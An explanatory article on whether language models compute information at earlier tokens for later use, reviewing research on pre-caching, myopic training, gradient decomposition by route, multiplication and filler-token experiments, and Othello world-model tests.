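# Which capabilities large language models compute in advance and store for later use

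## What does it mean for a language model to compute something in advance?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. At each token, the model outputs a probability for every token that could follow. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. Although this objective covers only the next token, trained models also compute things at one token that they only use at later tokens.

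*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two competing explanations for why a model's computation at one token can help it predict later ones. In pre-caching, the model learns to compute something at one token because doing so lowers the prediction error at later tokens. In breadcrumbs, the model computes what helps predict the next token, and some of it happens to help with later tokens too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies the same question for individual features rather than whole models. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal state whose strength represents some property of the text, such as being inside a quotation.

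### Tokens, layers and attention

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

We can picture the model's computation as a grid, with the tokens running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. Each token starts at the bottom of its own column as a vector, a list of numbers (2,560 in Google's small model Gemma 3 4B). This vector starts the residual stream at that position. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation, so the vector at any height is the starting vector plus everything the layers below have added. A final step, the unembedding, turns the vector at the top of the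 column into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two parts. The feedforward part, or MLP, works on each column separately. Attention moves information between columns, and a rule called the causal mask lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors derived from the residual stream. The key acts as a label that later tokens' queries can match, and the value is what those tokens receive if they do. The head compares the current token's query *q* with each available key *k* by computing *q·k*/√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and turns these scores into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values and writes it into the current token's stream.

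Each layer reads earlier tokens at that same layer, so layer 10 of a later token can use only what the model computed for an earlier token below layer 10. It can't use a result that the model first computes at layer 20 of the earlier token.

### What the cache stores

A language model generates one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Because of the causal mask, a new token cannot change anything computed for earlier tokens, so the software stores their keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache is large because each token adds a key and a value in every layer. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and each key and each value consists of four sets of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 136 kilobytes per token.

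The cache saves computation but adds no information to what is already in the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for both keys and values. A value is the normalised residual vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, and a key is the same vector multiplied by a different matrix and rotated according to the token's position, so both can be recomputed exactly from the residual stream. In layers whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, recomputing a key also requires the token's place within the window. The team had six models, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens with and without the cache, always taking the most likely token, and got identical text each time. The algebra already guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that real software follows the algebra.

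In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe generation as repeatedly applying one function to a growing text, *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ). In each round, the model *M* runs on the text so far, and the token it returns is appended. Only the tokens persist from one round to the next. They compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word before each reset.

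A model may be able to prepare something without writing it down, even if only tokens persist. The third column of the grid depends only on the first three tokens, so the model works out the same things there in every later round, even if it never wrote them down. Levy and colleagues also say that the internal states return exactly as they were. The person at the whiteboard would likewise rethink every earlier thought in the same order on each return before adding the next word.

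Computing in advance therefore means doing work in an earlier column of the grid than the one where the answer is due. Each column has a fixed number of layers, so a task that needs several sequential steps may not fit in one column. If an earlier column has already done some of the steps, the later column doesn't need to use its own layers for them, provided the result was ready at a low enough layer for the later column to read.

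### Why predicting the next token can reward preparation

During training, the model receives a whole passage at once and predicts the next token at every position. Each prediction has a loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the actual next token. The training procedure adds up the losses and computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the total. It computes this gradient by working backwards through every step that contributed to each prediction.

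Some of those steps lie in earlier columns. If the prediction at token 22 used the key and value of token 3, the error at token 22 sends gradient back through attention to column 3 and the weights used there. A change that worsens the prediction at token 3 can still lower the total error if it improves the prediction at token 22 by more. Wu and colleagues identify this gradient from later errors as the training signal for pre-caching, and they measured its effect by training models without it, which they call myopic training.

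This explains how a model can come to compute what Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction, meaning one that a perfect predictor of the immediate next token could do without. They trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where the colour of a piece in a far corner often has no effect on which moves are legal next. The colour is then useless at that point in the game, though it may determine what is legal ten moves later. Whether a feature is useless depends on the position, so a useless feature can become indispensable one token later.

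Preparing for later is only one way in which such a feature can arise. Take a single place in the grid, say layer 5 in the column of token 3. Rofin and colleagues sort the training signal by its route relative to that place:

- In direct learning the signal comes from the prediction of the token right after, here token 4, and passes through the place.
- In pre-caching it also passes through the place, but it comes from the predictions of later tokens, by way of attention.
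- In circuit sharing it does not pass through the place at all. The same weights operate in every column, so a feature that the model learns because some other column needs it can turn up here as well.

The three parts add up exactly to the gradient. Most features will be shaped by more than one part, and "a pre-cached feature" is shorthand for one shaped substantially by later errors.

The term "breadcrumbs" describes a feature that the model computes for the immediate next token and also uses at later tokens, rather than a route. Wu and colleagues did not consider circuit sharing, which is another possible reason for a feature to be present. A feature that doesn't help predict the next token therefore isn't necessarily there to help predict later ones.

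### One bracket

Consider a line of Python:

`weights = [3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3]`

Suppose each number, comma and bracket is one token. The opening bracket is then token 3 and the closing bracket is token 23, twenty tokens later. At token 22, the last number, the model has to predict the closing bracket. To do this correctly, it needs information that a bracket is still open and that the bracket is square.

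*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reviews a hand-written algorithm by which a two-layer transformer can do this. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all tokens so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as -1. The average is the nesting depth divided by the number of tokens, so 1/3 at token 3 and 1/22 at token 22. The feedforward part converts both averages into the same label, "depth one". In the second layer, a head at token 22 attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth label. This is token 3, whose type determines which closing bracket is needed.

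Token 3 supplies two facts about its bracket, the kind and the depth. The kind immediately helps predict the next token, because what follows a square bracket differs from what follows a round one. A model would learn to compute the kind for that reason alone, so the label is a breadcrumb when the model uses it again at token 22. The depth is close to useless at token 3, because knowing whether the bracket is inside another one barely helps predict whether a 3 comes next. If the model computes the depth there because doing so reduces the error at token 22, the depth label is pre-cached.

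The label at token 3 could also have arisen another way. At token 22, the depth is immediately useful because it affects whether a bracket can close at all. The weights that compute depth could have learned to do so from cases like that one. Since the same weights also run at token 3, they would produce the label there through circuit sharing. The label would be the same and just as useful at token 22.

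Look-ahead is a weaker notion than any of these. It means only that later tokens can be predicted, to some degree, from an earlier hidden state, whatever the reason. From the state at token 3, one could predict with great confidence that a closing square bracket will appear soon, but the token `[` is enough for that, because working Python closes its brackets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A simple probe of its internal states could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though no planning is involved.

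Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word and also causes it to write a context into which that word fits. Their example is a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that already represents *accountant* at this point, and writes *an* rather than *a* because of it, meets both conditions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires that the feature encode the later token and that suppressing the feature change the tokens before that one. A representation that a closing square bracket is due would fail the second requirement, because it may well help to produce the `]`, but the digits before the bracket would be the same without it.

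Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of storing and reading in a model that learned from data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which left few enough connections for a person to trace. At an opening quotation mark, the first feedforward layer computes one signal that a quotation has opened and another for whether the mark is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 later uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value to close the string with the matching mark.

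For nested lists, the same team found less preparation than the hand-written algorithm would need. The opening bracket contributes only an "open bracket" signal, which comes directly from the token, and a head at each later token averages this signal over the text so far to get the depth. Because the average shrinks as the text grows, Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would mislead the model. They did, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. So a model may also store just a simple marker at the early token and do the counting when it has to produce the answer. These are tiny models on tasks with only two possible answers, and larger models may divide the work differently.

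### Presence, use and origin

Three claims about the depth label at token 3 are easy to confuse, but each needs a different kind of evidence: that the label is present, that the model uses it at later tokens, and that the model learned to compute it because it helps at later tokens.

Researchers usually test whether a property, such as bracket depth, is present in hidden states by training a small model, called a probe, to read it from them. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require them to name the property beforehand. This network splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers then work out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it.

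Probe results can mislead in both directions. Wu and colleagues warn that a probe may learn to solve the task itself, in which case its success reveals little about the model. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, met a related problem when trying to read from a model's hidden states the path it had not chosen in a small symbolic world. A probe that could identify the chosen option could infer the other by elimination. When this was prevented, accuracy was 0.521, where guessing gives 0.5. Sion does not take this to show that the model lacked the information, since the result shows only that this probe failed to extract it from that location in the model.

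Researchers test whether a model uses stored information by interfering with the model while it runs. Ablation removes a feature or component by setting it to zero or, as Gao and colleagues do, by freezing it at its average value. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. For example, one could copy the state at token 3 from a line that opens with a round bracket into the run on the line above. If the model then closes with `)`, later tokens were relying on that state. Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream at a chosen strength to see how the output changes.

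Researchers commonly measure how much a prediction has changed with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original distribution *P* and a changed one *Q*, it is the sum of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all possible tokens *x*, and it is zero when the two are identical. If an ablation cuts the probability of `]` from 0.9 to 0.5, and we treat all other tokens as one outcome, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

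Models sometimes carry information about later text without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that a probe can read information about upcoming text at a line break in Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion, but that the text these models go on to write depends on the token of the last word instead.

Origin is the hardest of the three to establish. Suppose a probe finds the depth label at token 3, and ablating it there worsens the model's prediction of the closing bracket. Both results describe the finished model, so they would be the same whether the label came from pre-caching or from circuit sharing. Distinguishing the two requires going back to training, either to repeat it with one of the routes cut or to follow the gradient along each route as the feature forms. Rofin and colleagues did both with small transformers. For a large model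 they had only the final weights, from which they could estimate how direct learning and pre-caching compare around the end of training, but could not trace how the feature formed.

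## What is lost when training gives no reason to prepare for later tokens?

To measure how much a model depends on pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models in which one model could not learn it. Both models read earlier tokens in the same way, but in that model the error at a token cannot change what the model computes at earlier tokens. The difference between their losses shows how much the missing training signal improves the model's predictions.

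### Splitting the gradient by position

A transformer uses the same weights in every column of the grid. To separate the columns' contributions to the gradient, Wu and colleagues imagine that each column *i* has its own copy of the weights, θ*ᵢ*, and that all the copies are equal. If ℓ*ⱼ* is the expected loss of the prediction made in column *j*, the gradient of the total loss is

∇ℓ = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ*≥*ᵢ* ∂ℓ*ⱼ*/∂θ*ᵢ*

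Each term describes how the loss in column *j* would change if only column *i*'s weights changed. The sum leaves out pairs where *j* comes before *i*, because the causal mask prevents a column from affecting earlier predictions.

For a text of three tokens, this leaves six terms, which fill the diagonal and upper right of a three-by-three table. The diagonal terms, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), train each column to make its own prediction. The off-diagonal terms, (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), train a column to help with later predictions, which encourages pre-caching. A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, many of which may be tiny.

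Myopic training keeps only the diagonal terms. When a column attends to earlier columns, it receives an exact copy of their hidden states, but the gradient computation treats the copy as fixed numbers. The later column applies the key and value weights to this copy, so its error can still train those weights. A myopic model can therefore learn to find and read whatever the earlier columns contain, but it can't learn to store something there for later use.

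In the Python list example, a myopic model could still learn to look back from token 22 to the opening bracket and read its type. The error at token 22 could not train the model to compute the nesting depth at token 3, but the depth label might still appear there through circuit sharing, which myopic training does not remove.

### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

Wu and colleagues call a model myopic if no other weights would better predict the next token, given what the model has already computed in earlier columns. In symbols, its weights θ̃ must minimise Σ*ᵢ* ℓ*ᵢ*(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over θ, where θ is the current column's weights and the earlier columns' weights stay fixed at θ̃.

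The myopia gap is the lowest total loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest any model of the same architecture can reach. It cannot be negative. The team proved that myopic training converges to a myopic model under certain conditions, including that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. Real networks don't satisfy this condition, so in practice comparing two trained models gives only an estimate of the gap.

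The gap measures how much pre-caching lowers a model's overall loss, which can differ from how much pre-caching the model does. Suppose that preparing for later tokens raises an ordinary model's loss by 0.30 at current tokens and lowers it by 0.35 at later ones. The gap would be only 0.05, even though the model devotes considerable resources to preparation.

The local myopia bonus addresses this by comparing a trained model with a second model that reads the hidden states the first computed for earlier tokens but does no preparation of its own. The bonus is how much better the second model could predict the next token. In the example, it would be around 0.30, which would reveal a large sacrifice in next-token prediction despite the small gap.

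### A task that rewards early computation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *x*ₙ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a switch that is on with probability *p*. If the switch is off, the correct output is simply *x*ₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

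sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)

The sum starts one position back, so sin(10*x*ₙ) never affects the output at position *n*. Computing it there is still efficient, because the first layer of a two-layer model can compute one sine at each position, and attention in the second layer can then collect the last ten and add them. Without this preparation, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute the sum of their sines in a single feedforward step. That sum is hard to fit, because each sine runs through a full cycle whenever its *x* changes by about 0.63.

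The team trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences of 64 positions each. They measured error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and divided it by *p* because the sums are rarer when *p* is small. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Probability *p* that the switch is on | Chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine | Ordinary model's loss | Myopic model's loss |
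|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models almost solved the task, while the myopic models did little better than always answering zero, and no better at *p* = 1. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even at *p* = 0.01, where about nine in ten are never used. The model has little else to compute at each position in this task, so computing unused sines probably takes very little capacity from other work.

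Linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, showed where the ordinary models computed the sines. Before the first layer, the state at position *n* contained *x*ₙ but no sines. After the first layer, the probes could recover sin(10*x*ₙ) but none of the ten earlier sines. After the second layer, they could recover those too. In the model trained at *p* = 0.3, the ten earlier sines lay along a single direction, as they would if the model had stored only their sum.

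The probe could not have computed the sines itself. The correlation between *x* and sin(10*x*) is below 10⁻²⁰, so a weighted sum of the raw inputs is almost useless for predicting the sine. Circuit sharing can't explain the result on its own either. No column's own prediction depends on the sine of its input, so the training signal for computing it must have come from errors in later predictions.

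### GPT-2 small loses little on ordinary text

The result for natural language was very different. Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 small architecture (124 million parameters, released by OpenAI in 2019) from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token passages from MS MARCO, a dataset of web search questions and texts that answer them. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, a myopia gap of 0.12. This means the myopic model gave the actual next token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average.

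A third model could not read earlier hidden states, so it had to predict the next token from the current one alone. Its loss was 5.33. Compared with this model, reading earlier tokens lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit. Wu and colleagues attribute this to breadcrumbs. But myopic training leaves circuit sharing intact, so some of that 94% could come from features the model learned for use in other columns.

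To measure the local myopia bonus, the team trained a fourth model that read the ordinary model's stored states and devoted all its own computation to predicting the next token. It reached 3.26, a bonus of 0.02. An earlier informal post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, had argued that transformers will give up some accuracy on the next token for accuracy further on, and that they will prepare most at tokens that are easy to predict. This experiment suggests that GPT-2 small gives up little next-token accuracy, if any. The estimate is a lower bound, though, because a better-trained fourth model might have gained more.

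Rofin and colleagues explain what a myopic model cannot learn, and their explanation also helps account for the contrast between sines and prose. Some tasks require two rounds of attention. In the first, the model stores an intermediate result in one column, and in the second, a later column reads it. If that result never helps any column predict its own next token, training gives a myopic model no signal to compute it. All of their myopic models failed a small artificial task of this kind.

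In prose, the intermediate result often helps predict the very next token too. Suppose "Ms Okafor" appears in a text and "Ms" appears again a page later. A model can guess the surname by looking for the token that followed "Ms" the first time. This works only if that token's column records that "Ms" came before it. But knowing the previous token also helps predict the next one, so a myopic model would learn to record it anyway.

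The gap changed over the course of a passage. On a 100,000-token sample of books, the myopic model predicted better than the ordinary one at the start of the sequence, where there is little earlier text to draw on and it can use each column entirely for the next token. It fell behind as the preceding text grew longer. Over the whole sample, the loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one.

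This pattern suggests that 64-token passages understate the value of preparation. They are about as long as a short paragraph, so they can't show whether a model prepares at the start of a document for something hundreds of tokens later. Average loss doesn't show which tokens are affected. A gap of 0.12 could come from a slight increase in loss on every token, or from an increase of 1.2 on one token in ten and none on the rest. The average also doesn't show whether the missing preparation concerned names, grammar, facts or something else.

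### The gap grows with model size

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models from Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each one both ways on the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The gap increased with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. They conclude that pre-caching matters little in small language models but is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

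These runs started from finished Pythia models, because 10 million sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch. The finished models had already had every opportunity to learn pre-caching, which could distort the gap in either direction. If some prepared features survived the myopic training, the gap would be too small. But the gap could also be too large, because the myopic models had only 640 million tokens to replace a working solution, while the ordinary models could keep theirs. This may especially affect large models if they relied more on pre-caching.

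The informal post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* offers some independent support for the trend. It describes experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each architecture, whereas Wu and colleagues used the same settings for both kinds of training. The myopic models performed worse than the ordinary ones, by a minimal amount at the smallest size and by more as size increased. But the post gives no figures and describes the experiments as preliminary.

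Rofin and colleagues later found a much larger gap in tiny transformers trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models against 2.53 for ordinary ones. Losses on different texts are hard to compare, but the two teams also seem to have blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues block it before the key and value weights, so later errors can still train those weights. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after them, so the weights can learn only from a token's attention to itself. A model trained this way may also be worse at finding and using what earlier columns contain, which could explain part of the larger gap.

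Wu and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gradient directly, using checkpoints saved during the original training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. At each checkpoint, they computed the diagonal part and subtracted it from the full gradient to get the part that comes from later errors. The diagonal part was consistently larger, from which they infer that immediate prediction dominates training. But the size of a gradient is only a rough guide to its effect, because a small gradient that always points the same way can move the weights further than a large one that keeps changing direction.

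### Multiplication and the use of empty tokens

Prose may need little pre-caching because so much of what helps later also helps immediately. Arithmetic offers fewer such coincidences, since a partial product is no help in predicting the next digit of the question. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on 10 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They borrowed several formatting tricks from *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023). Each digit is a separate token, the digits run from the units upwards, and zeros fill every number up to the same length. With numbers padded to three digits, 62 × 34 = 2108 becomes:

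`2 6 0 * 4 3 0 = 8 0 1 2 0 0`

An answer counted only if every digit was right. Both models were almost perfect when either number had three digits or fewer, and both failed almost completely on two eight-digit numbers. The gap appeared on problems between these extremes. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model solved 99% of the problems and the myopic model 26%. With two five-digit numbers, the ordinary model solved 98% and the myopic model about 45%.

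Surprisingly, the order of the numbers mattered. When the eight-digit number came first and the four-digit number second, the ordinary model reached only 51% accuracy and the myopic model 41%. The benefit of pre-caching can therefore vary greatly even between two versions of the same calculation, which a single average over all problems would have hidden.

A further experiment tested whether models use the padding zeros as extra room for computation. It used new models trained on numbers of at most five digits, padded either to five digits or to ten. With ten-digit padding, the last five digits of each number are always zero, so they are trivial to predict. When the model reaches the zeros after the second number, it has already seen every digit it must multiply. An ordinary model can therefore learn to start computing the product there, before the equals sign. Training gives a myopic model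 no reason to compute anything at these positions beyond the next zero.

With the longer padding, the ordinary model did better and solved 99% of problems with two five-digit numbers. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% on those problems and from 98% to 43% on problems with two four-digit numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model gained nothing from the extra columns and that the longer input made it harder for the model to attend to the right digits.

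Both versions pad all numbers to a uniform length, so a more regular layout can't explain why the ordinary model improved. It plausibly improved because it had extra columns for computation, but we can't tell from accuracy scores what the model computed at the zeros. To establish that, someone would have to find partial products in those columns and show that changing them changes the answer.

Larger models can also use tokens that carry no information. In a Redwood Research experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer relatively easy competition math problems immediately, without written reasoning. Adding filler, such as counting numbers, before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Since counting is easy to predict, the useful computation at those tokens was presumably for the answer. But the experiment tested a model that was already trained, so it can't distinguish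 pre-caching from circuit sharing.

If filler columns do hold hidden work, myopic training might have a practical use. Wu and colleagues suggest that a myopic model could be easier to interpret, because everything it computes at a token would serve the next prediction. But the multiplication results show how much performance could be lost on tasks that need several steps, and the Pythia results suggest that this loss grows with model size.

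Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to prepare, even when the task demands it. The University of Chicago describes later work in which models with 2 to 12 layers stayed below 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers after standard fine-tuning, although nothing blocked the gradient from later errors. A two-layer model reached 99% after the researchers added one thing to its training to help it store and carry intermediate values. The university reports that the model's attention patterns then showed it caching partial products and retrieving them later. The ordinary model in Wu and colleagues' experiment had solved products of this size without such help. Its training data gave extra weight to short numbers, which may have let it learn the intermediate steps on easy problems first.

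## How can training reveal why a model learned a particular feature?

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model, so we can't use it to tell whether a model computes the nesting depth at an opening bracket because doing so there reduced later errors, or because the depth was useful somewhere else and the same weights are used in both places. Rofin and colleagues distinguish these causes for individual features. They pick one place in the grid, split each training step into parts according to the route its signal took relative to that place, and measure how far each part moved the feature towards its final form.

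### Splitting the gradient at one place

Take the residual stream in column *i* just after layer *k*. Let *G*ⱼ be the gradient of the loss in column *j*, which comes from predicting token *j* + 1. To find how much of *G*ⱼ passed through the chosen place, the team computes it again with a stop-gradient there, which treats the numbers at that place as fixed, just as myopic training does with earlier columns. If *S*ⱼ is the gradient that remains, then *G*ⱼ − *S*ⱼ is the part that passed through the place. This gives exact definitions of the three routes:

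- Direct: *G*ᵢ − *S*ᵢ
- Pre-cached: the sum of *G*ⱼ − *S*ⱼ over all later columns *j*
- Shared: the sum of *S*ⱼ over all columns

Because of the causal mask, earlier columns add nothing to the pre-cached part. When we add the three parts, every *S* cancels, leaving only the full gradient.

The shared part includes every training signal that doesn't pass through the chosen place. Suppose that place is layer 5 at token 3, and a later token attends to token 3's column at layer 2. The error at the later token then trains that column to hold something useful, which we would normally call preparation. But the signal enters the column below layer 5, so at layer 5 it counts as shared. A large shared part is therefore weaker evidence against preparation than it seems.

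### From a gradient to a feature

To connect these gradients to a feature, the team represents the feature as a direction *w* in the residual stream. They train a linear probe on the finished model for each layer and position, and use its weights as *w*. The feature's strength on a given text is the inner product of *w* with the residual stream at that layer and position.

The feature mismatch *R* compares this strength in a partly trained model, with weights θ, and in the finished model, with weights θ*:

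*R* = ½ (strength under θ − strength under θ*)²

The influence of a gradient part *G* is the rate at which the mismatch changes when the weights move slightly in the direction of *G*:

*I*(*G*) = d*R*(θ + ε*G*)/dε at ε = 0

By the chain rule, this equals the inner product of *G* with the gradient of *R*. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so this part of the step brings the feature closer to its final strength when the influence is positive and pushes it farther from it when the influence is negative.

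For example, suppose the depth feature has a strength of 1.0 in the finished model and 0.2 at an earlier checkpoint. The mismatch is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. The next training step raises the strength by 0.10, with the pre-cached part contributing 0.07, the shared part 0.05 and the direct part −0.02. Multiplying each contribution by the remaining distance of 0.8 gives influences of 0.056, 0.040 and −0.016, which total 0.080. The mismatch actually falls to ½ × 0.7² = 0.245, a drop of 0.075. The two figures differ because influence is a first-order approximation that treats the distance as fixed during the step. The difference shrinks as the steps get smaller.

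Each part's integrated influence is the sum of its influences over all training steps. For ordinary gradient descent with a small step size η, adding the three integrated influences and multiplying by η gives approximately the mismatch at the start of training, because the mismatch at the end is zero by definition.

This calculation needs the finished model from the first training step onwards, both to find *w* and to measure the distance still to go. Rofin and colleagues therefore train each model twice. The second run uses the same initial weights, random seed and data order, so it repeats the first exactly, and the team measures the influences during this run. They could instead have saved every gradient part during the first run, but this would have taken an enormous amount of disk space.

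Most researchers train transformers with Adam, which keeps a running average *m* of past gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. It then moves each weight in proportion to *m*/√*v*. Because of the squares and the root, running Adam separately on the three parts of the gradient would give steps that don't add up to the real one. The team therefore keeps a separate *m* for each part and a single *v* for the full gradient. The three averages add up to Adam's own *m*, so the three steps add up exactly to Adam's step.

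### Untied training removes circuit sharing

The team also retrains models without one of the routes. Myopic training removes pre-caching, and untied training removes circuit sharing.

In untied training, the researchers choose a position *m* and use one set of weights for the columns up to it and another for the columns after it. The later columns still attend to the keys and values of the earlier ones, and gradients from their losses still flow back through attention. The first set of weights can therefore learn to compute features that the later columns will use. But it can no longer learn a feature merely because computing it in the later columns helps their own predictions. Columns within each group still share weights.

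Myopic training can make a task impossible to learn. Untied training keeps the signal for intermediate results, and the model can still find the best solution, though each half has to learn its own version of any computation that both need. When the two restrictions are combined, nothing after position *m* can affect the first set of weights.

### Testing the method on two artificial tasks

Rofin and colleagues first tried the method on two tasks where they knew which features a model should need. Each sequence has ten random input tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten output tokens. In Majority, the outputs repeat the most frequent input token. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came right after an A. If several tokens tie, each output is a random choice among them. Take the input

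`A C B A C B A B B B`

The answer in Majority is B, which appears five times. In Conditioned Majority, the answer is C, which follows A twice, while B follows A once.

Majority needs only one round of attention. A head that attends equally to all the input tokens can find the most frequent one. Conditioned Majority needs two:

1. In the first layer, each column attends to the token before it and records whether that token was A. In the example, columns 2, 5 and 8 record that it was.
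2. In the second layer, column 10 attends to the columns with this record and averages their tokens. It finds two Cs and one B, and predicts C.

The record doesn't help the model predict the next token during the input, because that token is random regardless of what came before. Columns in the output phase don't need their own records either, because their answers depend on the records in the input columns. So neither direct learning nor circuit sharing gives the model a clear reason to compute the record, and the main training signal has to come from errors in later predictions.

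The team trained two-layer models under four conditions, using ten random seeds for each. The table shows their average accuracy on the first output token.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Only the myopic models fail on Conditioned Majority, as the analysis predicts. Their accuracy of 0.76 is still better than guessing, perhaps because a token that is common overall is also likely to be common after an A.

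The team also trained probes on the first layer's output to detect the relevant feature as the model processed the input. This feature was the most frequent token so far in Majority and whether the previous token was A in Conditioned Majority. In both tasks, the probes did worst on models trained with both restrictions, and restoring either pre-caching or circuit sharing improved probe performance.

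The integrated influences mostly gave the expected explanation. In Majority, the shared part dominated during the input, but this reversed at the tenth token, where the model first needs the feature for its next prediction. In Conditioned Majority, the pre-cached part was responsible for the feature in the untied model. The influences showed no clear pattern in the ordinary model, which uses the same weights for all columns. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the output phase led the ordinary model to learn a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut, instead of the two-step circuit. This would also explain why the untied model had slightly better accuracy and probe results.

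The unclear pattern weakens the validation because the ordinary model is the kind we usually want to explain, and Conditioned Majority was the task designed to bring out pre-caching. The pattern may accurately describe a model that learned something messier than expected, but the experiment can't confirm this because the team did not work out which solution the model had learned.

### Othello and the fragile board

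The team next turned to a disagreement about transformers that play Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The model receives only a list of the squares where players placed their discs, so it has to work out the colours if it needs them to predict legal moves.

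There is good evidence that language models trained on Othello represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

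Other tests have given less favourable results. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without representing the board coherently. Two different boards may allow the same next moves and differ only in what is legal several moves later, so they tested whole continuations. Their compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. Their distinction test checks whether, when two openings lead to different boards, the model allows some continuations after one and not the other.

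They applied these tests to two existing models. The one trained on real tournament games scored 0.00 for compression and recovered only 27% of the continuations that distinguish one board from another. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and recovered 100% of those continuations. The team then replaced one move in ten with a random legal alternative as the models played. The tournament model produced valid games 5% of the time and the synthetic model 97%, so this fragility depends heavily on the training data.

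These scores rely on a cut-off because a language model gives every move some probability. The team counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a test that doesn't need one. It also cautions that a probe can wrongly suggest a model's internal picture of the game is sound.

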